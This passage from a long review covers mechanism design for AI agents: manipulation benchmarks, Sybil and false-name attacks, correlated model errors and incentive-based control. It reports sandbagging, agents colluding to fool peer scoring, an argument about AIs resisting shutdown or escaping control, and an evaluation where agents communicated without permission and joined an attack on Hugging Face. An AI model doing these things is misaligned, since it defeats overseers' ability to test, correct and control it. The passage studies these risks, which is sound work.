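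Guo says the theorem shows that a bad assignment of prompts exists, not that such assignments are common. In tests on four models, Guo estimates that changing the prompt reversed a preference only 1.5 to 3.1 percent of the time. As a remedy, Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof rules, which can help an agent that reasons poorly about its rivals but don't give it a stable valuation. They may even make instability more harmful, because Guo's upper bound on the chance of a reversal grows with the number of decisions. If the price rises in steps of $0.50, as in Zhu and colleagues' auctions, an agent with a value of $30 has to decide about 60 times whether to stay, and a change in its valuation at any step could make it leave at the wrong price.

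### Can language models tell when a false vote pays?

Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that no ordinary voting rule for three or more options can make honesty the best strategy in every election, but it is still the best strategy in many. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a benchmark to test whether language models can identify those elections.

The benchmark has 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five options. Each election uses one of five voting rules, including plurality, approval voting and instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest option. The model casts one of the five votes. Its prompt contains its true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. A program tries every ballot the model could cast (at most 120) and records which would produce a winner the model prefers. In exactly half of the elections,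 at least one false ballot would produce such a winner.

In the earlier plurality election, the last of seven agents could keep out its least favourite option, A, by voting for B instead of C. The benchmark would count a vote for B as a successful manipulation. It would count a vote for A as a near miss, because a lie could help but the agent chose the wrong one. If ties went to B, no lie could help, so a vote for A would be a false manipulation.

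The paper gives results for three simple strategies but none for language models. A voter that always casts its honest ballot never manipulates, and one that follows the program's best answer always succeeds. A voter that picks a valid ballot at random finds a profitable lie in 22 percent of the elections where one exists. Its rate ranges from 13 percent under the Borda rule, which awards points by rank, to 30 percent under instant-runoff voting. A model would have to beat those random-voter rates to show any strategic skill.

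The random voter's rate of false manipulation is 93 percent because that is the average share of possible ballots that differ from the honest one. The benchmark counts any such ballot as manipulation, even if the difference can't affect the result. Under plurality, only the first choice counts, but a model that accidentally swaps its second and third choices would still be counted as manipulating. Counting only false ballots that could affect some election under the same rule would separate careless copying from attempts to manipulate.

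The benchmark also varies the instructions. One prompt asks for an honest vote, another asks for the best achievable winner, a third stresses that honest voting matters, and a fourth tells the model it is an expert on voting. Comparing the results would help show why a model votes honestly. If it finds profitable lies when told to seek the best winner but votes honestly when asked to, it is following instructions. If it never finds them, its honesty may only reflect a lack of skill, though it could also be hiding what it can do.

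Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study that reports these rates for language models, and none appears to have come out since. In a related study, *LLM Voting* (2024), Yang, Dailisan and colleagues found that the votes of GPT-4 and Llama 2 changed with the voting method and the order of the options, but they were comparing the models with human voters, not looking for lies that would benefit the voter. *Generative AI voting* (2026) examines how biased or inconsistent AI votes affect the result when AI represents people who didn't vote. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit did study manipulation, but with more than 100,000 small neural networks instead of language models. With limited information about the other voters, these networks learned to manipulate the Borda rule fairly easily and had more trouble with instant-runoff voting.

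The closest evidence about language models comes from the Boston rule, where they often found profitable lies after seeing everyone's preferences. They might do the same in an election if they could see the other ballots. Voters usually can't, but if agents announced their intentions or voted one after another in public, later voters would have much of the same information. Collecting ballots in secret and counting them all at once would make profitable lies harder to find.

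## What is a vote worth when agents can be copied?

An operator can win a vote without false ballots by entering more voters. The rules and experiments so far treated the number of participants as fixed, but an operator of AI agents can add participants in seconds by starting more copies.

Copying causes two problems. An operator can pass off copies of an agent as independent parties and collect votes or money that should go to others. Even if every agent has a different operator, agents that run on similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

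### Splitting a budget of votes

If each agent has one vote, an operator with 11 agents outvotes ten operators with one agent each. Quadratic voting seems to offer some protection, because each extra vote costs more than the last. Every voter has a budget of credits, and *n* votes on an issue cost *n*² credits. Voters who feel strongly about an issue can cast more votes on it, but ten votes cost 100 times as much as one.

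An operator can avoid the rising price by dividing its credits among several identities:

| Identities | Credits each | Votes each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

With *k* identities and *B* credits in total, the operator gets √(*kB*) votes. The operator spends the same 100 credits in every row of the table. If the planner gives each new identity its own 100 credits, four identities have 40 votes in total and a hundred have 1,000.

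The plan by Chandra and colleagues to let people vote on an agent's compute budget has the same weakness, because it also adds up square roots. In the earlier example, five people with a support of 100 beat an opponent who gave 36 units. If the opponent split those 36 units across nine accounts, giving 4 from each, they would have a support of (9 × 2)² = 324 and win.

A planner could instead charge one credit per vote. An agent would then gain nothing by splitting its credits among copies, but a voter with a hundred times the credits could cast a hundred times the votes, which quadratic voting is meant to prevent.

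Operators can also profit from false identities when a planner divides money equally among agents. Suppose ten agents share tax revenue of 100 and get 10 each. If the operator of one agent adds ten more accounts, each of the 20 accounts gets 5. That operator now collects 55 from 11 accounts, and the other nine agents get 5 each.

The planner may not be able to tell how unequal the population is. Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025), in *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, studied measures such as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and approaches 1 when one party has everything. If two operators have 10 each, the coefficient is 0. If one of them splits its money into accounts of 9 and 1, the coefficient rises to 0.3, although nobody's wealth has changed. Splitting can also hide inequality. Two operators with 15 and 5 have a coefficient of 0.25, but it falls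 to 0 if the richer one splits its money into three accounts of 5. Yaish and colleagues prove that false identities can change any measure that depends on more than total wealth. If a planner aims for equality, as the one in the AI Economist did, operators can therefore alter the measure it relies on.

### False names in an auction

The VCG rule makes honest bidding the best strategy for an agent with one identity, but not for an operator that can use several. Suppose a planner sells an hour on each of two machines. One operator values the pair at 80, and a rival whose job needs both machines bids 100 for the pair. If the operator bids honestly under one name, the rival wins and pays 80.

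Now suppose the operator enters two agents under different names. One bids 100 for the first machine and the other bids 100 for the second. These bids total 200, so both agents win. Under the VCG rule, each winner pays what the others could have had without it, minus what they get with it:

- Without the first agent, the most the others could have is 100, either because the rival gets both machines or because the second agent gets one.
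- With the first agent present, the others get 100, all of it from the second agent's machine.
- The first agent therefore pays 100 − 100 = 0. The same calculation gives 0 for the second agent.

The operator gets both machines for nothing and gains 80. The seller loses the 80 that the rival would have paid, and the machines go to the party that values them less. The operator's other agent is counted among "the others", so its inflated bid offsets the harm to the rival in the calculation.

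This trick carries some risk. If the rival had bid 150, the operator would have paid 50 under each name and lost 20 overall. The operator can guard against that by raising both false bids to 1,000. It then loses money only if other agents bid enough for single machines.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call a rule false-name-proof if honest bidding under one name is best whatever the others do. They prove that no false-name-proof rule for selling several different items always gives them to those who value them most. Their argument starts by assuming that such a rule exists:

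1. One bidder values the first machine at 7, another values the second at 7, and a rival values the pair at 12. The two single bidders should win, because 14 is more than 12. Neither can pay much more than 5. A bidder that valued its machine at just over 5 would also win and would refuse to pay more than that, so a bidder with a value of 7 could get the same low price by claiming the lower value.
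2. Now one bidder values each machine at 7 and faces only the rival. It should win both, and it can't pay much more than 10, or it would do better to pose as the two bidders in step 1.
3. Finally, a bidder values each machine at 5.50, so the pair is worth 11 to it and 12 to the rival. The rival should win. But this bidder can claim to value each machine at 7, win both, and pay about 10 for something worth 11. Honesty is not its best strategy, so the rule can't exist.

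Yokoo and colleagues show that the VCG rule is still safe from false names in markets where each extra bidder adds less value the more bidders there already are. This is true, for example, when the planner sells identical hours and no agent values an additional hour more than the one before. A single slot is safe too, because a second bid from the same operator can only raise the price. The rule becomes vulnerable when some jobs need several resources at once, like the rival's job in the example.

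### Telling identities apart

A planner that wants to stop false identities has to know whether two agents belong to different operators. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, the 2002 paper that gave the attack its name, considered a network whose members know one another only through messages. Members can ask newcomers to prove that they are distinct by doing something that a single party could not do alone, such as each solving a hard puzzle within a minute. Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

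- An operator with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest member can solve a thousand puzzles and present a thousand identities.
- If the tests take place at different times, even a weak operator can take them one after another and present as many identities as it likes.
- If members accept anyone that three existing members vouch for, an operator with three identities can vouch for any number of others.
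- If members rely on one another's tests but don't run them at the same time, a weak operator can get a different false identity past each group of vouchers. With 30 honest members and three vouchers per newcomer, it can present ten.

Douceur concludes that without a central authority, members can tell identities apart only if everyone has nearly equal resources, all tests happen at once, and newcomers need more vouchers than there are dishonest members. An open network that includes both laptops and data centres can't meet the first condition.

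Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as evidence that operators fabricate identities, because it had over 1.5 million agents but researchers found only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. These figures come from *Hacking Moltbook*, a blog post by the security company Wiz, which found the site's database exposed at the end of January 2026. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop because the site did not limit registrations, and it had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI system.

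Agents on Moltbook could vote on posts and build reputations, so an owner with the average number of agents, 88, could cast 88 votes on a single post. The figures don't show how many owners did this. Running 88 agents is a Sybil attack only if the owner passes them off as independent.

Banning self-promotion doesn't work if new accounts are free. ERC-8004, a reputation system for agents on public blockchains, doesn't let owners rate their own agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an owner can get around this rule by putting money into a new wallet and rating the agent from there. When the researchers removed the ratings they had flagged as coming from false identities, many agents had none left.

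### Remedies and what they sacrifice

| Remedy | What it needs | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Binding agents to operators | A trusted issuer of identities | Anonymity and open entry |
| Fees and deposits | Identities that cost more than they earn | Participation by poorer operators |
| Proof of personhood | One credential per human being | Privacy, and direct votes for companies |
| False-name-proof rules | No identity checks | Some of the gains from trade |
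| Detecting suspicious behaviour | Records of what accounts do | Honest agents that happen to act alike |

Binding agents to operators deals with the problem most directly. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes linking each agent's identity to a legal entity that has passed an identity check. A planner can then give each operator one vote or one budget, however many agents it runs. The link is essential because one operator can hold many genuine credentials. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists this case among its threats, describing it as a swarm of agents with individually valid identities.

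Whoever issues the credentials also gains power over who can take part. Reid and colleagues report that there is no widely trusted issuer of agent identities, and that people who run agents on their own machines have nobody to vouch for them. Credentials are also hard to withdraw without a central provider. Current systems rely on credentials that expire quickly, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months. Even strict checks leave a loophole, because a firm can register several companies. Yaish and colleagues note that people already spread wealth across shell corporations to avoid tax.

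*Fees* make false identities less profitable. Suppose quadratic voting charges 5 credits per identity, taken from the voter's budget. The operator with 100 credits now does best with 11 identities that cast two votes each. Each identity costs 9 credits, 5 for the fee and 4 for the votes, so the operator gets 22 votes for 99 credits instead of the 100 votes it could get without the fee. But the fee also reduces an honest voter with 9 credits from three votes to two. A refundable deposit is easier on honest operators, but it costs a dishonest one only the temporary use of its money unless somebody discovers the false identities and keeps the deposit.

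Some systems give new identities' votes very little weight until those identities build a record. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proves that this limits the influence of each false identity but not their combined influence. If a newcomer's vote counts for 0.01 and an established agent's counts for 1, an operator needs 101 newcomers to outvote the established agent. The paper therefore recommends combining low starting weights with registration costs for operators and limits on how quickly they can create identities.

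*Proof of personhood* gives each human one credential, based on, for example, a body scan or a network of acquaintances. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that neither method works for AI agents, because they have no body and an operator can duplicate them at almost no cost. No current standard guarantees that two AI voters are distinct. A planner can still require a verified person behind each agent, but people can rent out their credentials, and a company that runs agents can't be verified by a body scan.

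*False-name-proof rules* avoid identity checks. The simplest is to sell everything as one bundle to the highest bidder at the second-highest price. In the first step of the proof above, this would give both machines to the rival who values them at 12, even though the other two bidders could have got 14 from them. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) presents a rule that is also false-name-proof and produced more value than the single bundle in simulations, though it doesn't always find the best allocation.

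A planner can also look for groups of accounts that behave alike, as online marketplaces do to find fake reviews. This is less reliable for AI agents than for people, since agents with different operators may behave alike just because they run on the same model.

### When honest agents make the same mistakes

Whether a planner should discount the votes of similar agents depends on what the vote is for. Suppose twenty operators each send a copy of the same model to vote on how to divide a budget. Each copy represents a different operator's interests, so each should count in full. If the same copies vote on whether a merchant broke a rule, they are giving evidence about a fact, and the planner may learn little more from their agreement than from one copy's vote.

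The usual argument for deciding facts by majority vote is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose each voter is right 70 percent of the time and the voters make their mistakes independently. A majority of three voters is then right 78 percent of the time, and a majority of nine is right 90 percent of the time. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a general bound. If each of *n* voters is right with probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most exp(−2*n*(*p* − ½)²). With 101 voters who are each right 70 percent of the time, that is less than 1 in 3,000. When *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of nine is right 27 percent of the time.

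The theorem fails when voters make their mistakes together. Let *γ* be the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the voters always err on the same questions. Averaging *n* independent votes reduces the random variation to 1/*n* of a single vote's. With correlated errors, it falls only to (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*)/*n*. The group therefore has the same random variation as a smaller group of independent voters, whose size is the effective number of votes:

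*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*γ*)

If *γ* is 0, all *n* votes count, and if it is 1, together they count as one vote. For any *γ* above 0, the effective number of votes never exceeds 1/*γ*, however many voters the planner adds.

### Nine judges worth two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6.

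Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would have been if each model had kept its own error rates but made its mistakes independently. Three other tests gave similar results:

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single model | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (main test) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (second source) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
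| Choosing the better of two answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel was no better than its best member, but a planner often doesn't know in advance which model is best. In the main test the average model was right 67.5 percent of the time, so voting was 4.5 points more accurate than picking a judge at random.

Using models from different companies didn't make the errors independent. Errors were only slightly more correlated among models from the same company than across companies, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation from 0.391 to 0.456. More elaborate ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate models more weight, recovered at most 11 percent of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

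Unanimous votes were less reliable than they looked. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9 percent of those. In total, there were 51 pairs on which every model was wrong, though some chose different wrong answers. Kohli would have expected fewer than one such pair if the models' errors had been independent.

The main test counts an answer as an error when it disagrees with most of the human annotators, and some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the correlation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make different errors.

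### How many agents should have to agree?

When a vote decides whether to approve something, a planner can choose how many approvals to require. Suppose five independent reviewers each approve 80 percent of good proposals and 25 percent of bad ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The last two columns add up the errors, first with both kinds of mistake costing the same, and then with an accepted bad proposal costing four times as much as a rejected good one:

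| Approvals needed | Good proposals rejected | Bad proposals accepted | Loss, equal costs | Loss, bad ones cost four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 10.4% | 16.1 | 47.2 |
| 4 of 5 | 26.3% | 1.6% | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| 5 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.1% | 67.3 | 67.6 |

A simple majority is best if accepting a bad proposal is as harmful as rejecting a good one, but requiring four of five approvals is better if it is four times as harmful. These figures change if reviewers make the same errors. If the five reviewers were identical copies that always voted together, every rule would reject 20 percent of good proposals and accept 25 percent of bad ones.

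Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truthfulness of answers. They used half of the items to choose a threshold for each committee and the other half to test it. They calculated losses as in the table, but for a range of relative costs. Average loss was 60.25 under simple majority, 52.50 when they chose the threshold according to costs but assumed independent errors, and 50.77 when they also allowed for shared errors. Most of the improvement came from accounting for costs, although allowing for shared errors changed the threshold in 41 percent of cases.

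Asking one model repeatedly hardly helped. Li and Hai took three votes from the same model, with some randomness in its answers, and found that the majority was almost no better than one vote. They also derived the error that remains in an infinitely large majority when each agent is right with probability *p*:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *ρ* is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine the agents' votes, which is not the same quantity as *γ*. *ρ* averaged about 0.6 between freely downloadable models from different families. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of agents, each right 80 percent of the time, would be wrong as a group 14 percent of the time.

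Unanimous approval can even be a bad sign. Suppose good proposals usually get seven or eight votes out of nine, because at least one agent nearly always finds a fault. Most bad proposals get few votes, but some get all nine because the agents share a blind spot. A proposal with nine votes may then be more likely to be bad than one with eight. Li and Hai show that this can happen when agents' errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

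### Counting sources instead of agents

Agents can also share errors because they have read the same thing. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, considers two reports that agree, each from a source that is right 70 percent of the time. The chance that they are right is 84.5 percent if they are independent, but still 70 percent if one is a copy of the other. The planner sees the same two reports in both cases, so it can't tell from the reports alone how confident to be.

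Bara asked copies of a small language model to estimate a fictional company's revenue from a slightly inaccurate memo. From one report, Bara calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95 percent of the time, and it did so 94 percent of the time. When Bara combined 32 reports on the same memo as if they were independent, the range became much narrower and contained the true revenue only 26 percent of the time. With 16 reports, each on a separate memo, the range contained it 93 percent of the time.

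Identity checks can't prevent this kind of overconfidence, because 32 agents with 32 different operators may all have read the same memo. Removing reports that look alike doesn't solve the problem either. Bara tried software that grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations and counted each group as one source. Presenting the information differently changed the software's count by 1.4 groups on average, while quadrupling the real number of sources changed it by only 0.04.

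Bara argues that planners should instead track which evidence each report is based on. That requires honest records, and an operator has a reason to falsify them if it wants its agents to seem independent. Even accurate records can miss a common origin, for example when two documents both rely on a third that neither mentions.

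## What can a designer promise when the agents' aims and abilities are unknown?

In an auction, the planner knows what the participants can do, because they can only bid. A planner that puts AI agents to work knows much less. Training gives an agent abilities and aims that nobody fully specified, and after answering the planner's questions the agent goes on to write code, send messages or spend money. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, extend mechanism design to such agents. They study how a model's behaviour responds to rewards and permissions and leave aside how it works inside, much as an auctioneer can set good rules without understanding the bidders' brains.

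### Ability can be hidden but not faked

Economists call the private facts about a participant its type. In this model, a type *t* has four parts:

- *A*, the actions the agent is able to carry out
- *u*, how much it values each action in each possible situation
- *h*, what it believes about the situation at the start
- *π*, what it can find out before it acts.

An agent that orders supplies for a company may be able to handle orders of up to $80 or up to $100, and it may want to spend exactly what the company needs or somewhat more. The planner doesn't know which type of agent it has, but it needs to know which types are possible and how likely each one is. Saying that an agent "wants" something can just mean that its choices are stable. If its choices change with the prompt, the results apply to one prompt at a time.

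The agent begins by reporting a type. A test score or a record of past work also counts as a report if the planner uses it to decide what the agent may do. Bergemann and colleagues assume that an agent can fail a test on purpose but can't pass one that is beyond its ability. Nothing similar stops an agent from lying about its aims, so one that wants to overspend can claim that it doesn't.

Failing a test on purpose is called sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did worse on tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. A model could also come to behave this way without understanding its situation. If developers retrain every model they catch misbehaving, the remaining models may be those that misbehave only when unobserved.

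The other half of the assumption can also fail, because a weak agent can fake ability if it has seen the answers in advance or secretly passes the questions to a stronger model.

### Honesty and obedience

After the report, the planner recommends what to do and sets a reward for each action. A reward of minus infinity stands for a prohibition. The agent then learns more about the situation and chooses an action. The planner therefore needs it to be honest in its report and obedient afterwards, and checking these separately isn't enough. Suppose the planner watches strong agents closely and weak ones loosely, and a strong agent has these payoffs:

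| | Obeys | Disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Admits its full ability | 10 | 4 |
| Pretends to be weaker | 7 | 13 |

Lying alone costs the agent 3 and disobeying alone costs it 6, but doing both gains it 3.

To rule this out, write *t′* for the type the agent claims to be, *a* for the recommended action, *a′* for the action it takes instead, and *θ* for the situation. Honesty and obedience are best for an agent of type *t* if

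E[*u*(*a*, *θ*) + *r*(*t*, *a*, *θ*)] ≥ E[*u*(*a′*, *θ*) + *r*(*t′*, *a′*, *θ*)]

for every type *t′* that it can claim to be and every way of choosing *a′* from the actions it can carry out. Here *r* is the reward, and E is the average that the agent expects, given its own beliefs.

Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for this setting. Let *O* be the set of outcomes that any mechanism can produce in equilibrium. Let *O*_IC be the set that a planner can reach by asking agents for their types, recommending only actions that the reported type can carry out, and satisfying the inequality above. Then

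*O* = *O*_IC.

As in the classical version, the planner works out what each agent would have done and recommends it. The new step in the proof is that a more able agent can send any message a weaker one could, so any lie available to it under the new rules was already available under the old ones. The result also holds for several agents, whose types then include their beliefs about one another. As before, there may be other equilibria.

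### When failing a test pays

Suppose the company's need is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and its loss is the square of the gap between the need and what the agent spends. The agent sees the need, but the planner doesn't and can only cap spending. A higher cap helps when the need is large, but it lets the agent overspend more when the need is smaller. The best cap is $60 for an agent that always wants to overspend by $40, and $90 for one that always wants to overspend by $10.

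Now suppose a weaker agent can handle only $80 and overspends by $10, while a stronger one can handle $100 and overspends by $40. The planner would like to let the weaker agent spend its full $80 and cap the stronger one at $60. But the stronger agent would then deliberately fail the test to get the higher cap. If the two types are equally likely, the planner can do no better than capping both at about $71, so the test doesn't help.

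If the biases are reversed, the weaker agent gets a cap of $60 and the stronger one $90. The stronger agent has no reason to fail the test, and the weaker one can't pass it, so the planner does as well as if it had known both types. The value of testing therefore depends on whether more able models are also better aligned, which the theory doesn't establish.

### Scoring agents on their reports about each other

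A planner with several agents can use one agent's report to check another's. Suppose a company has two agents test a software update that is equally likely to be safe or faulty. Both see a clean result if the update is safe, but if it is faulty, one of them, at random, sees the fault and the other sees a clean result. The company wants both agents to install the update only if it is safe, but each agent would rather install it regardless.

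An agent that sees a clean result should believe there is a two-thirds chance that the other saw one too. An agent that sees the fault knows that the other saw a clean result. The planner asks both what they saw and awards points:

| Agent's report | Other reports clean | Other reports fault |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7 | 1 |
| Fault | 9 | −9 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that saw a clean result expects 5 points for saying so and 3 for claiming a fault. An agent that saw the fault gets 9 points for reporting it and 7 for hiding it. Honesty earns 2 more points in both cases. The planner also deducts whatever the agent gains from installing the update and prohibits every action except the recommended one, so only the score can influence the report.

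The points come from a standard formula, in which *β* is the set of probabilities that an agent of the reported type would give to the other agent's possible reports. The agent receives *Λ* times (2 × the probability in *β* of the other agent's actual report, minus the sum of the squares of *β*), with *Λ* set to 9 here. Lying lowers its points by *Λδ* on average, where *δ* is the squared distance between its true beliefs and those of the type it claims to be. If *M* is the most that any agent could gain by lying, apart from these points, honesty is best whenever *Λ* is at least *M*/*δ*.

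Bergemann and colleagues prove that a planner can use such scores to bring about any behaviour the agents can carry out, provided that every type has different beliefs about the other agents and the planner knows those beliefs. The scores can't separate a faithful agent from a disloyal one with the same beliefs, and if their beliefs are merely close, the rewards have to be very large. Suppose one type thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other agent will report a fault, and another type thinks 71 percent. Then *δ* is 0.0002, and if a lie could gain 1 point, *Λ* must be at least 5,000.

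The agents must also expect one another to be honest. In the example, one agent could always report a clean result and the other always report a fault. Neither could gain by changing its report alone, and the company would never install an update. If both always reported a clean result, they would get 7 points each, instead of the average of 6 they would get by being honest, and the company would install every faulty update. Each agent could do better by breaking this pact, so they would need a way to enforce it. Bergemann and colleagues leave collusion to future work.

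Some evidence suggests that peer scores can improve factual answers. Bergemann and colleagues cite work in which Qiu, Carroll and Allen used peer scores to train language models and recovered most of the accuracy the models had lost through earlier training to deceive. That work didn't test whether scores can reveal an agent's aims.

### Tying one agent's reward to another's action

A planner can also make an agent's reward depend on what another agent does. Suppose two agents each order electricity for one of two identical buildings. Both know that each building needs 100 units, but the planner doesn't. One agent likes to order 10 units too many and the other 10 too few, so left alone they order 110 and 90. The planner knows that their biases are equal and opposite, but not their size or which agent orders too much.

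Suppose each agent loses the square of the distance between its order and the order it prefers. The planner adds a penalty of 4.5 times the square of the gap between the two orders. The agents then order 101 and 99, because moving closer to its preferred order would raise each agent's penalty by more than it reduced its original loss. With a penalty of 49.5 times the squared gap, they order 100.1 and 99.9. The planner gets almost the right amount without learning the need or the biases.

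In the general result, the planner knows a curve that links the two agents' biases, and the further one agent leans one way, the further the other leans the opposite way. For example, if one agent's bias is always three times the other's, the planner has to penalise that agent about three times as heavily. The agents must know the true need and each other's biases. Unlike peer scoring, this mechanism has only one equilibrium.

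The method fails when the agents' biases don't lie on a known curve. If both agents prefer to order 10 units too many, they both order 110, and neither incurs a penalty because their orders match. This is a serious risk with language models, since even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Bergemann and colleagues describe designing rewards for such biases as an open problem.

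### Which rewards matter to an agent?

The general results need rewards that can grow without limit, that the planner loses nothing by giving, and that the agent values. The first two conditions hold most easily during training, where a reward is a number that the developer can multiply by a thousand. The third is harder to meet because the agent may not care about the reward, as with the fine *S* in *u* − *S*. If the agent gives the reward a weight of only 0.01, the peer scores must be a hundred times as large as they would be at a weight of 1, and if the weight is zero, no score is large enough.

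Paying agents may not solve this problem. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) assumes that agents maximise what users pay minus the cost of the task, but it acknowledges that this partly conflates agents with the companies that provide them. Paying the provider may still work, just as billing an operator can, but it costs the planner money.

Future permissions may matter to more agents, because an agent with almost any aim needs to be able to act. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the model to agents that change over time and whose conduct today affects what the planner lets them do tomorrow. In one version, losses from hidden information shrink over time, but losses from hidden actions may not. So even a planner that knew an agent's type perfectly could still have trouble getting it to obey. Permissions are also limited, and a planner that withholds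 them loses the useful work the agent would have done.

Permissions can also give an agent a reason to lie. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) studies agents that are scored in a way that rewards honest reports but need the planner's approval to act. Suppose an agent is 80 percent sure that its plan will work, and the planner approves only plans with a reported confidence of at least 90 percent. Under a common scoring rule, claiming 90 percent lowers the agent's expected score by 0.01, so the agent will lie if approval is worth 0.05 to it. A planner with unlimited rewards could make the score ten times as large, so that lying would lose the agent 0.1, but a planner with a fixed budget may not be able to.

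### Can incentives replace alignment?

Pierucci and colleagues argue that good rules can make compliance an agent's best response whatever it wants. They doubt that AI agents have anything like the guilt or concern for reputation that helps make people follow rules, so they rely on formal penalties, such as the fines and suspensions in the simulated Cournot market. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) see an AI agent that secretly pursues its own goals as an example of a problem economists have long studied in employees and sellers. They recommend the same remedies, such as monitoring, screening and pay that depends on results.

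This view is most convincing about suspension. Like a compute budget, suspension works even on an agent that doesn't care about fines, as long as the planner really controls the agent's access.

The opposing view is that sufficiently capable agents would not leave the planner in control. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book about superhuman AI, describes an imaginary city whose laws put mice in charge of its human residents. The humans would soon hold the real power despite the laws. Advanced AIs might still keep agreements among themselves, perhaps by inspecting one another's minds, but they wouldn't need to include people who couldn't enforce a claim. The analogy is about AIs far more capable than people, so it doesn't show that today's operators lack control.

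Agents can act outside the rules without being superhuman. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated without permission during a cybersecurity evaluation that should have kept them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation scored the agents, and that some agents had risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

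An incentive can therefore strongly affect agents and still push them to act outside the rules. The revelation principle doesn't cover such actions, just as the auction proof didn't cover deleting a rival's bid. Strengthening the incentive may not help either, since Törnberg warns that this may produce superficial compliance.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, accept that threats may fail but still rely on incentives. They argue that an AI with aims its owner dislikes already expects to be shut down or reprogrammed, so further sanctions add little. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of escaping control, which it values at 100, and it values shutdown at 0. Resisting is then worth 20 and complying is worth 0, and a threat of shutdown changes neither figure. If it could instead expect trade worth 30 by complying, complying would be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein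 therefore propose that advanced AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. They concede that these rights are not a complete solution.

The disagreement is then about whether people would have anything to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could keep a comparative advantage in some work even if AIs became better at everything, just as a lawyer who types faster than anyone else still gains by hiring a typist. If Anyone Builds It argues that people would be too slow and too weak to be worth including. No experiment with current agents can settle this, because those agents still depend on people for the computers they run on.

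*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) treats incentives as one layer of protection among several. It combines taxes on harm and rewards for good conduct with restricted environments, automatic cut-offs, and access limited to what each agent needs for its task. These restrictions don't depend on an agent's aims, but they can also fail if the agent finds a way around them.

In the supply-ordering example, a planner whose only tool is permissions gains more from a better-aligned agent than from a better rule. An agent that can handle any order but overspends by $40 has a typical error of $40 without a cap and about $27 with the best cap. An agent that overspends by only $10 has a typical error of $10 without a cap. A planner that knew the exact bias and could set rewards the agent cared about could cancel the bias completely.

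## How far do results from simulated societies carry over to real governance?

A planner that doesn't know how its agents will respond to a rule can test the rule in a simulation first. The conclusions it can draw depend on whether the simulated agents represent people or AI agents. If they represent people, as the workers in the LLM Economist do, the planner has to infer human behaviour from a language model's behaviour. If they represent AI agents, it has to infer from a small test population how agents with real owners and real money would behave. A simulation can be good for one of these inferences and bad for the other. For example, a planner may learn something from the theft and arson in Emergence World about the agents it will soon have to govern, but very little about human criminals.

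### Why a realistic population can give a wrong forecast

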